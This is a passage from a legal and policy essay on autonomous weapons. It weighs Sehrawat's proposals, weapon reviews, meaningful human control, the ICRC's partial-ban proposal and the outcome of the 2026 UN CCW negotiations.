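Sanders and Copeland argue that a state that reviews its weapons properly can reject inherently unlawful AWS and restrict others to circumstances in which they reliably comply with IHL. A reviewer can also examine an actual weapon and its intended use, whereas treaty negotiators must define categories that cover weapons nobody has built yet. Heyns wanted reviewers to take extra care with autonomous weapons by setting limits on time and place, rules on training and licensing operators, and controls on trade. If a reviewer had issued a written ban on using the convoy weapon on civilian roads, the ban would also be evidence against a colonel who ignored it.

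Current practice partly supports this argument. According to the ICRC, militaries generally use AWS only against targets such as missiles, radars and warships, and mostly where civilians are absent. Many of the weapons are fixed in place, and a human operator supervises almost all of them in real time and can intervene. A reviewer can predict fairly well what a stationary gun will do to incoming rockets. But the ICRC also reports that militaries are developing swarms and offensive loitering munitions, which wait in the air for a target, and are widening the range of targets and situations. Any good record the older systems have comes from restrictions that militaries are now loosening.

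The ICRC accepts that a rigorous review should already produce many of the limits it recommends. But it objects that states disagree about which limits existing law contains, so honest reviewers in two countries could reach opposite conclusions about the same weapon. It therefore considers reviews essential but not a substitute for internationally agreed limits. Asaro, who spoke at the same 2014 meeting as Heyns, raised the separate problem that a weapon might pass review for some uses and still do harm once many armed forces had adopted it, which one government's review of one weapon isn't designed to detect.

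Reviewers would do better work with agreed rules to apply, and the government conducting a weapons review is also the one that wants the weapon. A new treaty wouldn't bind states that refused to join it, and its members would still need national reviewers to apply it, but these limits don't show that review alone is enough. Article 36, a British group named after the provision, would combine the two approaches. Its *Evaluating ‘meaningful human control’ in weapon review processes* proposes a new legal instrument that would set out how national reviewers should assess whether a weapon allows enough human control.

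### Meaningful human control

In *Filling the Empty Box*, Amoroso and Tamburrini credit the group Article 36 with putting meaningful human control at the center of the debate about autonomous weapons. The abstract of Sehrawat's 2025 article defines such control as the degree of human agency and moral responsibility that remains in decisions to use force. He emphasizes informed human conduct in both deliberate targeting, which armed forces plan in advance, and dynamic targeting, which deals with targets that emerge during an operation.

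The definition describes a scale, so a reviewer would also need to know how far along it a weapon must be to qualify. Sehrawat proposes including requirements for human control in weapon reviews and operator training, and building that control into every stage from design through use. He also calls for operational constraints, transparency and accountability.

Davison's chapter is more specific about what control at each stage could involve:

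- During development, engineers test the weapon in realistic environments and the military writes limits into its instructions.
- At activation, a commander who understands the weapon and the area decides whether to use it, and can set its task, targets, range of movement and operating time.
- During operation, a person may supervise it and cancel an attack. Davison considers this necessary when the earlier controls can't ensure compliance with IHL.

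Sehrawat seemed to ask for less human control in 2021. Drawing on Stürchler and Siegrist, he wrote that superior programming and "strict reliability testing" could suffice to make an AWS predictably comply with IHL within its intended operating limits. In that case, he thought, it would be permissible to limit human involvement to activating the weapon properly, so a commander could check the area, switch the weapon on and leave it to operate.

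There is little evidence that Sehrawat changed his mind. In the 2021 remark, he already assumes human work in design and testing, and he is referring only to a weapon that has proved predictable in defined conditions. In the same paragraph, he says states have a duty to control or supervise the development and employment of AWS. The 2025 abstract still allows for lawful and ethical deployment, and control "through use" needn't mean that a person approves each strike. His emphasis has clearly moved from reliable machines to human agency, but he doesn't say in the abstract whether he would now reject a well-tested weapon that nobody supervises after activation.

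The United States objects to "control" as the standard. The Defense Department's 2012 directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and American delegates defended that wording at the UN talks in 2016. They argued that an operator could control every part of a weapon and still exercise almost no judgment if he only pressed a button by reflex to approve its recommendations. The officer who spent 20 seconds on each Lavender target came close to approving them by reflex. Automation can also carry out a person's intention better than manual control, as when a guided missile corrects its course toward the target its operator chose.

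The American objection is a good argument against any rule that only counts how often a human presses a button. It has less force against Sehrawat's definition, which concerns agency and informed conduct and so already includes much of what the Americans mean by judgment. "Appropriate" is also no more precise than "meaningful". Good judgment at launch isn't always enough, because a commander who can't recall his weapon can't act on late news like that which stopped the arrests in Nablus.

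## Ban or regulate: Sehrawat, Human Rights Watch and the UN talks

Some weapons may leave too little room for human judgment however carefully a state reviews them, and states could agree never to use those weapons. In 2012, Human Rights Watch demanded a ban on all fully autonomous weapons. Its demands have since narrowed, and Sehrawat's objection to a ban fits the 2012 demand better than the newer ones.

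### What the campaigners want

Stop Killer Robots is a coalition of non-governmental organizations, including Human Rights Watch, that campaigns for a treaty. In *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), the coalition asks states to negotiate binding rules within a year, prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, and secure meaningful human control over the use of force. Human Rights Watch (2026) welcomed a UN draft that combined prohibitions with regulations, and urged states to adopt it as it stood or in a stronger form.

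The campaign doesn't explain why people should be off limits as targets when tanks are not. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the fullest reasons. A soldier who is a lawful target can become a protected person within a minute if he is wounded or surrenders. The ICRC finds it hard to picture realistic combat in which a weapon could attack people by itself without creating a significant risk of violations. It also warns that police forces, armed groups and criminals could acquire such weapons. A tank is an easier case because it remains a military object, though its crew can also surrender.

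A ban would also sidestep the accountability gap that Human Rights Watch described in *Mind the Gap*, at least if states obeyed it.

Stop Killer Robots also points to reports linking military AI to serious harm to civilians in Gaza and Iran. These reports are weaker support for a treaty on autonomous weapons. One of them is about Lavender, a system in which a person approved each target. The ICRC treats computer tools that help people decide as a separate subject, so states could ban AWS without restricting Lavender.

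### Anderson and Waxman's case against a ban

Sehrawat calls prohibitory treaties "unworkable and ethically questionable", citing Anderson and Waxman's *Law and Ethics for Robot Soldiers* (2012). He seems to give two reasons: autonomous weapons are certain to arrive, though gradually, and their precision has humanitarian advantages.

Weapons tend to become autonomous gradually, which makes a ban hard to draft. An air-defense gun might at first need its crew to approve every shot. The next version might fire unless the crew objects, and a few years later the same crew might be watching six guns. It isn't obvious which of these upgrades a treaty should prohibit.

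Negotiators have made some progress on this. The definition in the CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *Rolling Text* (2025) covers a system that can find, choose and attack a target without a human operator intervening, even if an operator set the target's parameters beforehand. The second version of the gun probably meets that definition, since it can fire when the crew does nothing. Checking compliance is harder, because a drone with its autonomous mode off may look identical to one with it on.

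These weapons have arrived, as forecast, but that doesn't settle whether a ban would be useless. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) offers blinding lasers as a counterexample, since states prohibited them before their use became widespread. The comparison is awkward because the ICRC also writes there that autonomous weapons are "here – and spreading fast".

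Anti-personnel landmines are a closer match, because armies already had huge stocks of them when most states agreed to a ban. But the United States, Russia, China and India never joined that treaty, and Finland, Poland and the Baltic states have since left it. Such treaties can work among states that want them, but Sehrawat's pessimism is better justified for states that expect to need the weapon.

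The precision argument is less convincing, because precision helps a weapon hit its target and the main worry about AWS is which targets they will select. In the convoy case, 30 people would still be dead even if every round had landed exactly where the software directed it. The ICRC says that today's most technologically sophisticated conflicts have brought "widespread and indiscriminate devastation" rather than better outcomes for civilians. That doesn't show that autonomy caused the devastation, or that cruder weapons would have killed fewer people. Still, the ethical objection is strongest against a total ban, which would take away any autonomous weapon that did save civilians, while a narrower ban might leave it in use.

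### Existing law and a general ban

Sehrawat ends his article with four possible solutions. The first is to apply existing law. He cites the argument that armies must comply with customary law when they use AWS, as with any weapon, and that states and individuals can be responsible for violations depending on the facts. He finds this inadequate because the existing frameworks were not designed for weapons that leave humans out of the decision, and he wants new laws specifically for them.

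Sehrawat is partly right, since command responsibility does assume a human subordinate. But he goes too far when he writes that "war crimes cannot be measured with the existing laws and standards", a claim that a commander on trial could use in his defense. According to the ICRC, existing law already obliges a commander to ensure that every strike an autonomous weapon might carry out will be lawful, across the whole area and period in which it is active. A human therefore makes the decision that Sehrawat thinks is missing when the weapon is launched. The ICRC also wants new law, to add to these duties.

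The second option is a ban, but Sehrawat takes no position on it here. He notes that IHL can make a weapon illegal in all circumstances, then says his article isn't about banning AWS. This is odd, because 18 pages earlier he called prohibitory treaties unworkable, and 10 pages earlier he called a ban a "reasonable and necessary measure" to prevent offenses.

### Weapons for defense only

His third option is to develop AWS only for defense and ban offensive ones. His first example is Iron Dome, Israel's system for shooting down rockets and shells. Sehrawat reports that it had intercepted over 1,700 since 2011 and can distinguish dangerous projectiles from those that will land in unpopulated areas. Following the scholars Daphné Richemond-Barak and Ayal Feinberg, he calls it "strictly defensive" because it gives its user no immediate offensive advantage and doesn't directly harm enemy combatants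 or civilians.

That is true of rockets, which have nobody on board. But Sehrawat adds that an Iron Dome battery can also engage aircraft, which may have pilots and passengers. The crew of the USS Vincennes believed they were defending their ship when they shot down the Iranian airliner. Limiting AWS to defense would probably reduce such mistakes, but someone would still have to be held accountable for those that happened.

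The word "immediate" also matters, because a government that expects to stop most incoming rockets can attack its neighbor at less risk to its own towns. The law does little to separate offence from defence. Additional Protocol I defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary "whether in offence or in defence", so soldiers have the same duties to civilians in both. States could still agree on a list of permitted defensive uses, such as intercepting rockets, which would be easier to apply than a general test of who is defending.

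The SGR-1, a stationary South Korean sentry gun at the Demilitarized Zone, is a harder example for Sehrawat. It is defensive in that it can't be used to invade, but it targets people. He quotes the scholar Heather Roff, who said the gun could originally detect, target and shoot intruders from two miles away. She compared it to a "really sophisticated landmine". It could be as dangerous to a North Korean soldier trying to defect as to an infiltrator.

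Sehrawat says that the SGR-1 now needs a human operator to approve each shot. He accepts Asaro's explanation that South Korea made the change because it had received "a lot of bad press" about killer robots. The evidence for this isn't strong, because Asaro campaigns against such weapons and Sehrawat takes the story from a news article quoting another outlet. If the story is true, public pressure changed the weapon without a treaty. But the SGR-1 would also no longer be an example of an autonomous weapon used for defense, because a person decides whether it fires.

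His account of Iron Dome has a similar problem. He calls it autonomous because it can engage targets "without human interference", but on the next page he says that such systems "have a human element" and that it is therefore feasible to hold the commander liable. Both statements could be true if a crew supervises the system and can call off an interception, as the ICRC says the users of some other defensive systems can.

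Sehrawat doesn't show that Iron Dome works that way. If it does, it is a human-on-the-loop weapon, and his article is about weapons with the human out of the loop. Also, when a crew has only half a second to object, as the C-RAM's does, a court has very little conduct to judge.

By the end of the discussion, he largely stops relying on defense. He lists further uses for weapons guided by a human operator, including "carrying out strikes in hostile territory", which isn't defensive in any ordinary sense. He seems to care mainly that a person takes part. Yet he admits that secrecy makes it unclear what part people play in choosing and firing on targets.

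### A standard of care for commanders

Sehrawat is most definite about his fourth option, standard operating procedures for AWS. He wants the military to set standards for design, maintenance and operation so people know in advance which conduct could make them personally liable. A commander who failed to meet the standard of care could then face punishment.

The colonel in the convoy case already has a duty to take feasible precautions, but lawyers could argue for months about what was feasible. Suppose his army had written four rules for the weapon:

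- Read the test report before using it.
- Obtain aerial footage of the road no more than 30 minutes old.
- Keep the weapon off any kind of road that the tests didn't cover.
- Ground it after a suspected misidentification.

The prosecutor would then have to show that the rules applied to the colonel, that he knew or should have known them, and that he broke one. If the last footage was from the previous evening, the prosecutor could prove the breach from its time stamp, without examining the software. To convict the colonel over the deaths, the prosecutor would probably also have to show that fresh footage would have revealed the families.

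Sehrawat mentions elsewhere that American military law punishes dereliction of duty, and failing to follow a procedure fits that offense much better than it fits murder. But dereliction would be a modest charge for 30 deaths, and breaking an army's internal rules isn't in itself a war crime.

The bigger weakness is that armies would write their own rules. An army that wanted few restrictions could require only that the commander switch the weapon on correctly, and a commander who had done so could cite that standard in his defense. Sehrawat wants legal advisers to help draft the procedures and take part in decisions under them. That would help, although the advisers would usually work for the same army. He also recommends rules on computing artifacts, from an effort led by Keith Miller, under which designers, developers and commanders share responsibility. Those rules concern moral responsibility,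 so legislators would still have to define the offenses.

Sehrawat also calls for a separate doctrine of command responsibility for "modern technology such as drones and AWS", but he gives the proposal only one sentence and doesn't list the doctrine's elements. He gives more indication of what it might involve earlier in the article, where he follows Stürchler and Siegrist in suggesting that future law might extend a commander's duty to supervise soldiers, by analogy, to the AWS under his direct command.

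A statute along those lines could make a commander liable if he knew or should have known that a weapon was likely to attack civilians unlawfully and failed to take reasonable steps within his power to prevent it. It would drop the requirement that a subordinate commit a crime, which is why the present doctrine fails. The operating procedures would then be evidence of which steps were reasonable. The two proposals are stronger together, though Sehrawat never connects them.

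It's less clear why drones need the new doctrine. Sehrawat himself says the Predator and Reaper are remote-controlled, and a commander can already be liable for the crimes of a human crew.

### Sehrawat and the ICRC's two-part proposal

Sehrawat rejects a general ban, but he is best described as a supporter of regulation who leaves room for a partial ban covering all offensive AWS. He doesn't quite endorse the partial ban, saying only that Iron Dome or semi-autonomous systems "might provide a solution". He also doesn't explain how states would ban offensive AWS without the kind of treaty he considers unworkable.

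The ICRC also wants to ban only some autonomous weapons. Its proposal would prohibit those that are unpredictable and those that target humans directly, and would restrict the rest by limiting their targets, area, duration, scale and situations of use. In its longer position paper, the ICRC adds requirements for effective human supervision and the ability to intervene and deactivate the weapon.

It would also limit these weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks and radars. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that temporarily carries soldiers. The bus is a lawful target during that time, but it may be carrying civilians again by the time an autonomous weapon strikes it.

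The two approaches would sort the same weapons quite differently:

| Weapon | Sehrawat's defensive option | ICRC's proposal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Iron Dome intercepting rockets | Allowed | Allowed with restrictions |
| SGR-1 firing at people without human approval | Allowed, if guarding a border counts as defense | Prohibited |
| A predictable AWS sent to destroy enemy radars in an offensive | Prohibited | Allowed with restrictions |
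| The weapon in the convoy case | Prohibited, if attacking supply lines counts as offense | Prohibited if unpredictable, and otherwise kept off roads with civilians |

The ICRC's approach seems better, because the danger to a civilian depends more on what a weapon targets and how predictable it is than on whether the army using it is attacking or defending. Almost any government can describe its operations as defensive, but it would find it harder to claim that a weapon used against people targets only equipment such as radars. But the ICRC is asking armies to give up uses of AWS that they may consider lawful and valuable, and the negotiators in Geneva have not gone that far.

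### The UN talks

The parties to the CCW have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. In 2019 they endorsed guiding principles, one of which requires humans to retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Sehrawat reports a similar consensus in the expert group, so his view that the machine should not be punished is uncontroversial there. The principle does not specify which human is responsible.

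In July 2026 the group had a much more detailed draft. As the ICRC describes it, the draft would prohibit using lethal AWS whose effects people can't anticipate and limit as IHL requires. It would also require human judgment and control, testing in realistic and varied conditions, and systems whose operation people can trace and explain. These requirements could set an international minimum for Sehrawat's operating standards. But the draft did not prohibit targeting people, and the drafters had removed the restriction of targets to objects that are military by nature. The ICRC still considered it a sufficient basis for negotiations.

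The group adopted its final report by consensus on September 4, 2026, according to a UN transcript, but the agreement was limited. In another transcript, Turkey states its understanding that the references to control and human judgment create no new legal standards, and says that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument.

Most governments want to go further. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the chair's text, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025). By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots counted more than 70 such states.

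In November 2025, 156 states voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, Asia Times reported. The 2026 resolution received 163 votes in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. These votes are a weak guide to who would sign a treaty, because a government can support a resolution expressing concern without accepting any limit on its own weapons.

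At the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, in November 2026, Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries proposed launching negotiations. Midway through the week, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the CCW works by consensus, so one country can block an agreement. The parties agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Human Rights Watch called the result "disappointing", according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026).

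Magnus Løvold, who followed the final night of the talks, works for Lex International, a group that advocates a treaty. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) writes that at about two in the morning the parties were considering a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and both were gone by 3:30. He says the United States had also worked to weaken the text, and calls the September report "heavily watered-down".

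This looks like good evidence that treaties banning these weapons are unworkable, but it also counts against the new international rules Sehrawat wants, because Russia objected to restrictions as well as prohibitions. If a treaty needs the consent of every major military power, his rules are no more workable than a ban. His operating procedures have better prospects, since an army can adopt them without anyone else's agreement.

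A majority of the parties to the CCW, which Stop Killer Robots puts at 65, can get around a veto by having a negotiating conference convened under Article 8. By the group's count, 66 parties had already said they were ready to negotiate on the chair's text, though some may be less willing to do so over Russian and American objections. Even without the major powers, a treaty could bind its members and make these weapons harder to defend in public, which may be what happened with the SGR-1.

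In 2023 India voted against the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons. It has argued that binding rules would be premature and that discussions belong in the CCW. Sehrawat's doubts about treaties that ban these weapons partly overlap with India's position, but he bases them on Anderson and Waxman and doesn't present them as India's.
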